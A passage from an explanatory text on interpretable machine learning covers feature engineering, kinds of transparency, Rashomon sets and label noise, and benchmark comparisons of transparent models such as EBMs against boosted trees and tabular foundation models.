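*An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling* (Heaton, 2017) tested which derived features four types of model could learn on their own. Each of ten artificial datasets had random inputs and a target computed from them with one formula, such as x₁/x₂. A model that could learn the target would not need that feature supplied by hand. The models were a neural network with five hidden layers, a support vector machine, a random forest (100 decision trees that vote or average their predictions) and boosted trees. None of them is transparent, but the last two consist of trees and share some of their weaknesses. Heaton counted an average squared error above 0.05 as a failure.

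| Derived feature | Neural network | Support vector machine | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of "yes" answers in 50 columns | learned | learned | failed | failed |
| Ratio of two features | failed | failed | learned | learned |
| Ratio of two differences | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| Distance between the roots of a quadratic equation | learned | failed | learned | learned |

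All four models passed the other six tests, which included differences, squares and logarithms. The result for counts is the most useful one for transparent models. A forest of 100 trees could not count the 50 answers, since a tree would need a separate branch for every combination of them. A weighted sum, the simplest model here, can do it easily by giving every column the same weight. The result for ratios suggests that a column for BMI, or for debt divided by income, could help even a neural network.

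These experiments are old, and Heaton did little tuning. The pass mark also ignores the target's scale. In one test that every model passed, the target was 1/(5x + 8x²) for x between 1 and 10, which never exceeds 0.08, so a model that always predicted zero would have passed too. The ratio of two differences has the opposite problem, since it becomes enormous when the two numbers subtracted in the denominator are close.

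### Why a readable form is not enough

A tree with one split on BMI is easy to understand partly because people know what BMI is. A split on "PCA 1 > 2.3" is harder to understand because principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the columns of a table with weighted mixtures of them. *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*, a lecture from MIT CSAIL, shows a tree with such splits for Californian house prices. Anyone can follow its yes-or-no questions, but they learn almost nothing about why a house is expensive.

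Lipton's article gives names to what is missing. People use "transparent" in at least three senses, and a model can have one kind of transparency without the others:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the inputs and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand how the training procedure behaves. For a linear model they can prove that it arrives at a single solution, but for a deep network they have no guarantee that training will work on a new problem.

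The PCA tree is simulatable but not decomposable. A large EBM is roughly the reverse, because each curve makes sense but nobody can hold hundreds of them in mind. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Belle and Papantonis (2020) observe that even a neural network could be simulatable if it had no hidden layers (*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*). A tree with 20 levels can have over a million leaves, though each prediction takes at most 20 tests.

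Lipton concludes that a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to compete with a deep network, and each transformation can make the model's inputs harder to understand. The deep network uses raw or lightly processed inputs, which people can still understand. In earlier work with hospital records, Lipton and colleagues found that linear models came close to a neural network only when they used features that were hard to interpret.

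The argument is right about the inputs, but decomposability also requires the weights and steps to be understandable, and a deep network's thousands of intermediate numbers are far from understandable. The argument also holds better for a blood-pressure reading than for a pixel. Engineering doesn't always make a feature obscure, since doctors find BMI easier to use than height and weight separately.

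A model's weights can mislead even when every feature is clear. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a flu-risk model can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. If frail people are more likely to get vaccinated and the model has no other sign of frailty, vaccination will appear to increase flu risk.

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) drew on their work in five fields to list properties that make a feature understandable. One project gave child-welfare workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The model was a linear regression with more than 400 handcrafted features, all in plain English. Most of the workers' confusion and distrust still came from the features (one was "role of child is sibling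 is FALSE"), not from the model or the type of explanation.

| Property | Requirement | Poor example | Better example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes that the users know | x12 | age |
| Human-worded | Is phrased as the users would phrase it | gender is male: TRUE | gender: MALE |
| Understandable | Is a real-world quantity that users can reason about | log(humidity) | humidity |
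| Meaningful | Has a believable connection with the outcome | colour, for a car's top speed | horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Trackable | Leads back to the raw data | average pulse alone | average pulse beside the recording |
| Simulatable | Users could recalculate it themselves | yearly miles travelled | total miles travelled per year |

"Yearly miles travelled" fails the last test because it could be a total, an average or a trend. The pneumonia data had a worse problem. The heart-rate column contained 0 for 91% of the patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The column's name is readable, but a user who took the values literally would mistake 0 for a measured heart rate.

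The properties that matter depend on the user. Zytek and colleagues found that security analysts preferred the original network logs to any summary of them, because they had to investigate specific web domains. For teachers of online courses, an abstract concept such as "participation", which combines hours of video watched with homework attempted, was more useful. The team drew its list of properties from its own projects and describes it as a first version. The list is better evidence of what confuses people than of what improves their decisions. The team had little earlier work to build on. Of the 106 papers they reviewed that mentioned interpretable features, only 30 offered a definition and one measured interpretability with users.

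Making features easier to understand also has risks. A developer could include race in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", and a reader of the model would not see that race affects the score. Restricting a model to features that already make sense to experts can lower its accuracy, because the model can't use patterns that nobody expected.

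## Why noisy outcomes let simple models keep up

On some tabular data, a deep network predicts almost no better than a scorecard or a short tree, even though it can represent far more patterns. In 2018 FICO released credit records for a competition in explaining black-box models. Each row has 23 features from a person's credit history and a label for whether that person defaulted. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong et al., 2024) compares seven methods on these records. Accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for an additive risk model that people can read. A neural network with eight layers reached 72.2%. Each method's accuracy varied by about two points between test sets, so most of the differences between methods mean little.

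The models reached similar accuracy but relied on different features. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's loss, its penalty for wrong predictions, increased.

| Model | Accuracy | Loss increase: outside risk estimate | Loss increase: recent credit inquiries | Loss increase: share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
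| Support vector machine (curved boundaries) | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

Logistic regression depends mainly on a feature that the additive risk model hardly uses. The columns probably overlap, so different columns can give a model much the same information. Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film with four conflicting accounts of one murder.

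### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) built a theory on this effect in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. Let F be a class of models, such as all trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest error. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a margin θ of the lowest:

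Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set:

Rashomon ratio = models in the Rashomon set / models in F

Some classes have infinitely many models, such as weighted sums with decimal weights. For these, the ratio compares volumes instead of counts.

The seed company's 400 wheat fields give a small example of a Rashomon set. The crop mostly failed where the variety didn't suit the soil. A rule predicts success or failure for each of the four combinations of variety and soil, so there are 16 possible rules. The best rule predicts failure for both mismatched combinations and makes 80 mistakes (20%). Each of the next two predicts failure for only one of them and makes 120 mistakes (30%). With θ = 0.03, the Rashomon set contains only the best rule, so the Rashomon ratio is 1/16. With θ = 0.10, the set also includes the next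 two, so the ratio is 3/16.

The size of the set therefore depends on how much error the analyst will tolerate. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as a typical tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, the banana tree and the vision transformer would count as equally good, even though the tree makes more than eight times as many mistakes.

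### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. The argument needs some measure of distance between models, such as the average difference between their predictions. It starts from a complex class of models with a simpler class inside it, and has two premises:

1. The Rashomon set of the complex class has room for K separate balls. A ball consists of all the models within a distance δ of its centre, and the centres are at least 2δ apart.
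2. Every model in the complex class has a model from the simple class within a distance δ.

By the second premise, there is a simple model within δ of each centre, so each ball contains a simple model. The balls lie inside the Rashomon set, so the set contains at least K simple models, all with an error within θ of the best. Mathematicians call K a packing number because it counts how many balls fit.

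Suppose a bank's most accurate model is a jagged curve of default risk against debt, and every curve within two percentage points of it has almost the same error. If a step function with six steps stays within two points of the jagged curve, it also has almost the same error, so it is in the Rashomon set too.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Rudin and colleagues defend it by pointing out that shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and that any collection of boosted trees is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. But that single tree may be much too deep to read. The FICO records are better evidence. An optimising algorithm took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven leaves and about 72% accuracy.

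The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because "simple" only means that a model belongs to the simpler class, which could consist of trees with 500 leaves. If only large trees come close enough to the complex models, the theorem gives no reason to expect a small one. It also doesn't show how to find the simple model. Searching for the best sparse model is generally NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The Rashomon set that matters for future predictions consists of models with a low error on all possible cases, and nobody can observe all of those cases.

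Having many good models doesn't guarantee that one of them is simple. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), large neural networks also come in many versions that perform equally well but differ in their internal mechanisms. No known scorecard performs nearly as well as any of them.

As an easy test, Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several different kinds of method on the same data. If all of them do about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a simple model may be worthwhile.

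### What noise does to a gap in accuracy

Label noise is the randomness in an outcome that remains after the features are known. One of two borrowers with identical records may lose a job, and no model could have predicted which one from the records.

A short calculation shows the effect on accuracy. Take a model with accuracy a, and flip a share r of the labels at random. A correct prediction stays correct if its label doesn't flip, and a wrong one becomes correct if its label does:

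new accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + (1 − 2r)a

The first term is the same for every model, so the gap between two models is multiplied by 1 − 2r. With r = 0.3, accuracies of 95% and 85% become 68% and 64%, and the gap falls from 10 points to 4. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates of label noise in real datasets from 8.0% to 38.5%. A 10-point gap would shrink to 8.4 points at the lowest of those rates and 2.3 at the highest. The more accurate model stays ahead as long as r is below one half.

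Now suppose that 40% of the wheat labels flip. On average, the best rule's error rises from 20% to 44%, and that of the next two rules from 30% to 46%. All three are now within 3 points of each other, so the Rashomon ratio at θ = 0.03 rises from 1/16 to 3/16. The two added rules are simpler than the best rule. Each needs a tree with three leaves instead of four, and a weighted sum can express either of them but not the best rule.

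Noise makes a simple model nearly as good in practice only when it comes from chance events rather than recording errors. If hailstorms and lucky rain really did reverse 40% of the outcomes, the simpler rule makes only about 8 more mistakes in 400 than the best one. If clerks instead recorded 40% of the harvests wrongly, the simpler rule still misjudges 40 more real fields, and the bad records only make the gap look smaller. Semenova and colleagues mention both clerical errors and chance events in people's lives as sources of noise.

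Noise also changes which tree an algorithm prefers. For the algorithms that compare whole trees and charge a price λ per leaf, the total to minimise on noisy labels is

r + (1 − 2r) × error on the original labels + λ × leaves

Dropping the constant r and dividing by 1 − 2r doesn't change which tree comes out lowest, and leaves

error on the original labels + λ / (1 − 2r) × leaves

With λ = 0.01 and r = 0.3, the penalty per leaf rises from 0.01 to 0.025, so a leaf must remove 2.5 mistakes per hundred original cases, instead of one, to be worth adding. Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this for any class of models and any such penalty on complexity in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*. They also report results on eight real datasets on re-arrest and credit, where one would expect a lot of noise. Trees with four to ten leaves were enough to match black boxes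 on all eight, with five leaves for COMPAS and four for a set of German credit records.

### The path from noise to a simpler model

The calculation treats both models as finished before the noise arrives. In practice a computer has to train them on the noisy labels, which tends to hurt a complex model more because it can fit the noise as well as the pattern. Semenova and colleagues describe a path with four steps:

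1. Noise makes the loss more variable. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct prediction as 0, the variance is a(1 − a). For the model whose accuracy fell from 95% to 68%, it rises from 0.048 to 0.218.
2. Greater variance makes the training error a less reliable guide to the error on new cases.
3. The analyst notices during cross-validation that the model does much worse on held-out data, and switches to a simpler class, for example by limiting the depth of the trees.
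4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones.

The packing argument then applies to the new class, so an even simpler model may do just as well.

For the second step, they prove a bound. With a probability of at least 1 − q, every model that is close to the best on all possible cases satisfies

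true error − training error ≤ (2 / 3n) × log(M/q) + √( (2σ² / n) × log(M/q) )

where n is the number of training examples, M is the number of such models, and σ² is the largest variance among them. If σ² rises from 0.048 to 0.218, the square-root term more than doubles. Nobody can calculate the bound for a real problem, since M and σ² depend on unseen cases, but it shows which quantities matter.

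In their main experiment, the team flipped labels in four real datasets and trained CART trees on the results. At a fixed depth, the gap between training and held-out accuracy widened as the noise increased. When the team used cross-validation to choose the depth, noisier labels led to shallower trees. Boosting behaved similarly and used fewer trees on noisier labels.

The team also computed Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets, for trees with depths from 1 to 7 and for linear models with one to four features. The ratios fell as the models became more complex. On 12 datasets, the team flipped up to 25% of the labels, made 25 random draws at each noise level, and listed every good tree of depth four. On average, adding noise increased the number of good trees. COMPAS and FICO, which were already noisy, had more good trees than cleaner datasets such as Car Evaluation.

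These results support the direction of the argument, but they don't show how close the simple trees came to the best black box at each noise level. Random flips are also more uniform than real noise, which may affect some groups of people much more than others. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

Whether noise leads analysts to simpler models also depends on how much data they have. In the bound, 100 times as many examples would make the square-root term ten times smaller, all else equal. An analyst with millions of noisy records therefore has less reason to simplify than one with a few thousand, and a complex model may keep any advantage it still has despite the noise.

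### Breiman's trade-off and Rudin's reply

Breiman's 2001 "Two Cultures" article put forward both the Rashomon effect and the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Many statisticians of the time assumed that a simple formula, usually a linear one, had generated their data, and they drew conclusions from its weights without checking how well it predicted. Breiman objected that when several formulas fit equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, a good fit can't show which one describes nature. He preferred algorithms such as random forests, which he judged by their accuracy on new data, and accepted that people couldn't read them. He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, and gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

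Rudin (2025) answers Breiman in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She argues that his two observations conflict, because when many good models exist, some are likely to be simple. She thinks he missed this because his simple models were linear models and CART trees, while hers include GAMs and optimised trees, as long as they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. The two hardly disagree about the models he compared, where Breiman was probably right, since linear models are rigid and CART chooses its splits greedily. He had no computer that could search for better trees.

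Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), wrote in a published comment on Breiman's paper that all his models with 27 to 36 features had performed equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm. Hoadley's credit data and the 2018 competition records both come from the same company, so benchmarks covering many kinds of tables are needed to establish how common such results are.

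Rudin also explains why researchers formed such different impressions. In some problems, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, the input determines the label. She puts computer vision and language in this group, and agrees that complex networks dominate both. In other problems, such as predicting re-arrest, people with identical records go on to do different things. Researchers who worked on the first kind of problem saw new algorithms make huge improvements, while those who worked on the second saw tiny gains that were hardly worth the effort.

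She learned this from the New York project on electrical failures, where her team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, partly from trouble tickets typed by dispatchers. Boosting and support vector machines predicted no better than logistic regression, so the team lost no accuracy by choosing the model that the power engineers could read.

Rudin writes that complex networks haven't made a dent in many noisy problems "because they can't". This is too strong as a general rule. At r = 0.3, four points of the original ten-point gap remain. Her argument also requires the simple class to represent the pattern well enough, which noise doesn't guarantee. The original wheat records are noisy, yet an analyst who tried only weighted sums would have missed the four-leaf tree and made 40 more mistakes.

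### Noise and features are separate conditions

All these arguments compare models that receive the same features, so they can't show whether the features capture what matters in the raw input. Poor features can make a clear-cut problem look noisy. Suppose a model receives only a review's word count and whether it contains "refund". Some 12-word reviews containing "refund" are complaints and others praise the shop for a quick refund, so the label looks partly random, even though anyone who read the reviews could tell them apart.

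A researcher could run ten methods on those two features and get nearly the same accuracy from each. That similarity would suggest that a simple model is worth looking for, and it would probably match the other nine. A network given the sentences themselves could still beat all ten. The banana study showed the same pattern on a small scale, since a more flexible model gained little from the colour averages and the vision transformer gained more from the photographs.

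It is therefore clearer to ask separately how random the outcome would still be given the whole photograph or text, and whether anyone has turned that input into meaningful features.

| Outcome, given the full input | Meaningful features available? | Example | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Yes | Loan default from credit records | A simple model can match a complex one |
| Nearly settled | Yes | Banana grade from average colour | A simple model comes close if the features fit the label |
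| Noisy | No | Manhole fires from the text of trouble tickets | Noise narrows the gap, but lost information still costs accuracy |
| Nearly settled | No | Whether a review is a complaint | A deep network has a clear advantage |

A simple model can do well without noise if the classes are far apart. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its labels are not noisy, but almost any method works well on it. But if the labels exactly follow a complicated formula, very few models do well, and a simple one loses a lot of accuracy. A simple model that imitates a black box has this problem, because the black box's predictions are a complicated function without noise. The same model might lose little or no accuracy if it learned from the real outcomes instead.

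The manhole tickets show why language doesn't belong entirely in Rudin's first group. A ticket is text, but whether a fire follows depends partly on chance. Suppose a list of warning words correctly classifies 75% of situations as dangerous or safe, and a network that reads whole tickets correctly classifies 95%. If chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes, the list predicts fires with 60% accuracy and the network with 68%. Noise has cut the gap from 20 points to 8, which could still matter a great deal to a repair crew. Rudin's team found that more complex methods predicted no better from the data they had prepared. They couldn't test whether a transformer would predict better from the original ticket text, because transformers did not exist when the project began.

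For noisy tabular data, Rudin and colleagues recommend first measuring the accuracy of black boxes, then trying to match it with a modern transparent method. With text, at least one black box should take the original words as input, because a network given only the handcrafted features can't be used to find what those features leave out.

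## How large the accuracy gap is on tabular data

Transparent models have their best chance of matching black boxes on tables with named columns, and researchers have now tested them on hundreds of such tables. Some researchers found no meaningful difference between transparent models and the strongest black boxes, while others ranked transparent models near the bottom. These results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tables and a ranking doesn't measure the size of the accuracy gap.

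### Ten models on one health survey

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on a 2022 telephone survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The task was to identify respondents who had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. Of 442,067 people, 25,108 (5.7%) said they had. Dozens of earlier studies had used this survey and reported AUCs of about 0.89.

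The team suspected target leakage, meaning that some features are consequences of the outcome the model predicts. Two of the 39 features looked especially doubtful: an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack, so a model that uses these features is partly inferring the heart attack from the care that followed it. The team removed features in stages they had fixed before training any model, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

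| Model | AUC, all 39 features | AUC, without the two leaking features | AUC, 15 self-reported features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| Conventional neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
| TabPFN v2 (tabular foundation model) | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |
| TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

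Removing the two leaking features lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. That is about eleven times the gap between the best and worst of the ten models without those features, which was 0.0045. CatBoost and the EBM differed by only about 0.0009. In 10,000 pairs of people, each with one person who has had a heart attack and one who hasn't, CatBoost gives the higher score to the person who has had one in 8,439 pairs, and the EBM does so in 8,430.

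The team had decided in advance that a difference in AUC below 0.005 would be too small to matter. By that standard, the EBM was no worse than any of the other nine models at any stage. But with the leaking features removed, the whole spread among the ten models was smaller than this margin, so plain logistic regression falls within it too. On this survey, the EBM improved on logistic regression about as little as the black boxes improved on the EBM.

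The models differed far more in speed than in accuracy. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds. With default settings, TabICL took 3.5 seconds to read in the training rows and then 1,154 seconds, or about 19 minutes, to score the same people on a graphics processor. Newer foundation models can process the training rows once and store the result, so a ratio of ten thousand to one probably overstates their disadvantage.

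The study also tested whether readability was useful. At the cut-off the team chose for screening, the EBM identified 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women, and a boosted-trees model had almost the same gap. Editing the EBM's terms for sex and adjusting its constant for each sex nearly closed the gap. Setting separate cut-offs for men and women worked equally well, and can also be done with a black box. The EBM's pair terms, which combined sex with age, general health and smoking, did show where the gap came from.

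An EBM gives the exact importance of each feature, so the team could also check post-hoc explanations against those values. LIME missed about four of the ten most important features, no matter how many samples it used.

All ten models lost less than 0.002 in AUC when the team applied them unchanged to 430,755 respondents from 2023, so the near-tie was not specific to one year's data. But the data still come from one survey, with self-reported answers and a noisy outcome, and simple models tend to perform about as well as complex ones under those conditions. The two foundation models are also old, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones may behave differently.

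### Comparisons across many tables

Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites this comparison as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Among the GAMs, the EBM and a neural GAM called IGANN best combined the two.

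Billa and colleagues then ran a much larger test of their own on 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a quantity, and 79 classification datasets, where the outcome is yes or no. By their count, they tested 16 interpretable methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, though four types of model appear in both groups. The methods included linear models, decision trees, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. The experiments took more than 700,000 training runs.

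For regression, the ranking was stable, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top, and a dataset's characteristics, such as how linear it was, predicted which model would do best. For classification, no ranking held across datasets, and the same characteristics barely helped in choosing a model, so someone predicting a yes-or-no outcome has to try several transparent models. The methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

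This study didn't include boosted trees or deep networks, so it can't show how far transparent models fall behind them. Its datasets also come from a standard collection, and the team removed rows and columns with missing values, which are common in practice.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) introduces a classifier that adds up a limited number of short patterns, and tests it on 24 real datasets and 16 artificial ones. Its average AUC was within 0.014 of that of tuned boosted trees, and it had between a fourteenth and a twenty-eighth as many parts to read. EBMs were more accurate than the new classifier by a small but statistically significant margin, but they used much larger tables of values.

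The average obscures differences between datasets. The new classifier beat every other method, including boosted trees, on datasets where two features matter only in combination, as variety and soil do in the wheat fields. It did worse where the outcome depended on three or more features at once. Krishnamoorthy built the artificial datasets to test such combinations, so they provide little evidence of how often real tables contain them.

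### From boosted trees to pretrained networks

The most demanding comparison is *TabArena*, a public leaderboard whose maintainers keep adding models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept only 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data, tables derived from images, and datasets with no real prediction task. Of these 51, 38 are classification tasks and 13 are regression. The team tried up to 200 random settings for each model and used settings recommended by the EBM's developers, so the EBM had a fair chance.

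At the launch in 2025, boosted trees and neural networks were close. CatBoost ranked first when each model used its single best setting. When the team averaged predictions from several differently tuned versions of each model, a neural network called TabM moved ahead. On small tables, the tabular foundation model TabPFN v2 already beat both.

A tabular foundation model does most of its learning before it sees the user's table. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one was built. A computer generates a random network of causes and effects, in which each quantity is a random function of the ones before it. Some of the quantities become the columns of an artificial table, and one becomes the outcome. The transformer receives some rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the others, and training then adjusts its weights. This process is repeated for more than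 30 million artificial tables.

Given a new table, the transformer takes the labelled and unlabelled rows together and makes its predictions without changing its weights. Cheng and colleagues cite a study which found that several of these models finish with a fairly simple comparison between the new row and similar labelled rows. This comparison is still hard to read because it measures similarity between learned representations of the rows, which have no names.

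These models rose to the top of the leaderboard in 2026. TabArena rates them with Elo, a chess rating system in which a model gains points by beating other models on a dataset. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the ratings from June. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports new ratings from September for a model by the company Prior Labs, and Cheng and colleagues give a snapshot from October.

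| 2026 | Foundation model | Its Elo | LightGBM (boosted trees) | Expected wins over LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | TabPFN-3 | 1673 | 1433 | 80% |
| September | TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1404 | 93% |
| October | Kumo-Tabular | 1957 | 1411 | 96% |

Erickson and Purucker, who led the work on TabArena, are now on the team that develops TabPFN-3.5, so an outside check is useful. The October snapshot, from a competitor, gives TabPFN-3.5 almost the same rating, 1859, though the model had fallen to fourth place. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) likewise puts the best tuned trees and conventional networks more than 300 points below every size of Kumo model.

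TabArena leaves out several kinds of table that are common at work. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, adds grouped tables, where a model must predict for a hospital or country absent from the training data, temporal tables, where the test rows come from a later period, and tables with more than 100,000 rows. Jäger and colleagues report that tuned conventional networks still did best on all three kinds in September. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on grouped and temporal tables when the researchers left out the large tables and gave it each row's group, which the benchmark normally removes. On grouped tables of all sizes, adding the group information raised it from ninth place to fourth.

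The foundation models' overall lead is smaller on BeyondArena too. In the October ratings, Kumo-Tabular would beat the best conventional network on about 76% of BeyondArena's datasets, compared with 94% of TabArena's.

### Where transparent models stand

In the June ratings, the EBM had 1272 points and the linear models had 962. Codesota's list has one entry for each of 18 types of model, and the EBM ranked 16th and the linear models last. By October, neither was among the top 39 of TabArena's 99 entries. BeyondArena doesn't include an EBM, and its best linear entry ranked 37th of 41.

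A difference of D points translates into an expected share of wins:

share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

LightGBM's 161-point Elo lead over the EBM in June therefore means that it would win on about 72% of datasets. TabPFN-3, with a 401-point lead, would win on 91%. The EBM clearly loses to both, but Elo doesn't measure the size of each win. If CatBoost beat the EBM on every dataset by 0.0009, the gap between them on the heart-attack survey, it would have a very large Elo lead, but hardly any user would notice the difference.

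TabArena also publishes a measure of distance, called improvability. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3*, give the formula for one dataset:

improvability = (model's error − lowest error of any model) / model's error

It is the percentage of a model's error that would disappear if the user switched to the best model for that dataset. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. Lennart Purucker published both measures for the 38 classification datasets in *New LBs*, around the time of the launch. The last column below converts each percentage into an AUC for an imaginary dataset on which the best model reaches 0.900.

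| Model, tuned and averaged | Elo | Improvability | AUC if the best is 0.900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabM (neural network) | 1574 | 8.2% | 0.891 |
| LightGBM | 1537 | 9.8% | 0.889 |
| CatBoost | 1479 | 9.1% | 0.890 |
| EBM | 1356 | 14.9% | 0.882 |
| Random forest | 1214 | 16.6% | 0.880 |
| Linear model | 998 | 29.2% | 0.859 |

On this imaginary dataset, the EBM is 0.007 behind LightGBM and the linear model is 0.030 behind. Many users would accept the first gap for a model they can read, but the second is harder to accept. The EBM is also more accurate than the random forest, a black box, so giving up transparency doesn't automatically improve accuracy.

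In the same files, the EBM with default settings has a higher Elo than LightGBM (1265 against 1198), so it wins on about 60% of datasets. But its improvability, which measures how far a model is from the best on average, is worse (16.6% against 15.4%), so it must lose heavily when it loses. The EBM seems to be competitive on most tables and well behind on a few, and someone with a particular table needs to know which kind it is.

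Improvability can also mislead when errors are tiny. If one model has an AUC of 0.998 and another 0.999, the first has an improvability of 50%, although both are nearly perfect. Jäger and colleagues found this in their own results, where TabPFN-3.5 appeared to trail a version of Google's TabFM mostly because of two datasets, on contaminated hazelnut spread and Polish bankruptcies, where the AUC was above 0.997.

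TabPFN-3.5 leads LightGBM by 424 Elo points on TabArena's 36 smallest datasets and by 721 on the 15 largest. But the difference in improvability hardly changes, from 9.1 percentage points to 10.3. The foundation model wins more consistently on large tables, probably because larger test sets make a small advantage show up more reliably.

The EBM in the table above is an average of several EBMs, which is harder to read than one. A single tuned EBM does slightly worse, with an improvability of 15.6%. More importantly, Erickson and colleagues tested every model on the columns as they found them, and they note that feature engineering could raise accuracy and change the ranking. Rudin's claim is about models after preprocessing. The TabArena results refute the idea that a transparent model can usually match the best black box without feature engineering. They don't show how much of the gap a subject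 expert could close with new features, or whether the black boxes would gain as much from the same features.

### Which tables have a large gap

A numerical outcome is the clearest sign that a linear model will be less accurate. In the October results for BeyondArena, the Elo ratings imply that the best linear model would beat tuned LightGBM on about a quarter of the classification datasets but only a tenth of the regression datasets. The gap in regression error is also large. If the best model for a set of house prices had a typical error of $10,000, then at the average improvability for regression, LightGBM's error would be about $10,900 and the linear model's about $13,200.

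This fits the stable ranking that Billa and colleagues found for regression. To predict a quantity, a model has to capture the whole shape of the relationship, and a straight line can't follow a curve. Predicting a yes-or-no outcome often only requires putting the cases in roughly the right order, which a straight line can do even when the true relationship is curved. An EBM can follow the curve, so much of this gap is specific to linear models rather than transparent models in general.

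Combinations of three or more features are also a problem for EBMs, because each term normally includes at most two. If experts expect such a combination, for example a drug that is dangerous only for older patients with weak kidneys, they can add a column for it by hand. Otherwise, a more flexible model has an advantage that tuning the EBM will not remove.

Noise narrows the accuracy gap and may weaken the foundation models in particular. The program that generates artificial tables for TabAbax discards those whose outcome is too hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues warn that TabAbax may therefore do worse on real tables with a weak signal, which they say are common.

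The number of rows is a less reliable guide to the size of the gap. More rows let a flexible model learn finer patterns, but the gap was negligible on the heart-attack survey, which had hundreds of thousands of rows. The survey had few fine patterns, or at least none that any of the ten models found. For classification, then, fitting an EBM and a strong black box and comparing their accuracy is a better way to estimate the gap than relying on a table's description. If the black box is a foundation model that needs no tuning, fitting it now takes seconds or minutes on most tables.

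That comparison should also check for leakage. A gap can be small because every model relies on the same column that gives away the answer, as all ten did with the 39 survey features. Their agreement at 0.89 made the task look easy but didn't reveal the mistake, and finding it required knowing what a chest scan is for.

The results differ when columns contain text. Jäger and colleagues tested their models on 108 tables with entries such as names, addresses and notes. The two versions that read the words directly ranked first and second by a wide margin, ahead of the same model using word statistics. Most of those entries were short. On 20 other tables with longer free text, the advantage over earlier models was larger than on the full benchmark, half of which is tables with images.

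## What is lost when text is reduced to features

The simplest way to turn reviews into a table like the bank's is to give every word in the vocabulary its own column.

### Turning a review into numbers

A bag of words represents a text only by how often each word occurs in it. For example, the reviews "Good coat, good zip" and "Bad zip, slow refund" use six different words between them, so each review becomes a row of six counts, and the order of the words is lost.

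TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) changes the counts so that words common to all the texts matter less:

TF-IDF = count of the word in this text × log(N / number of texts that contain the word)

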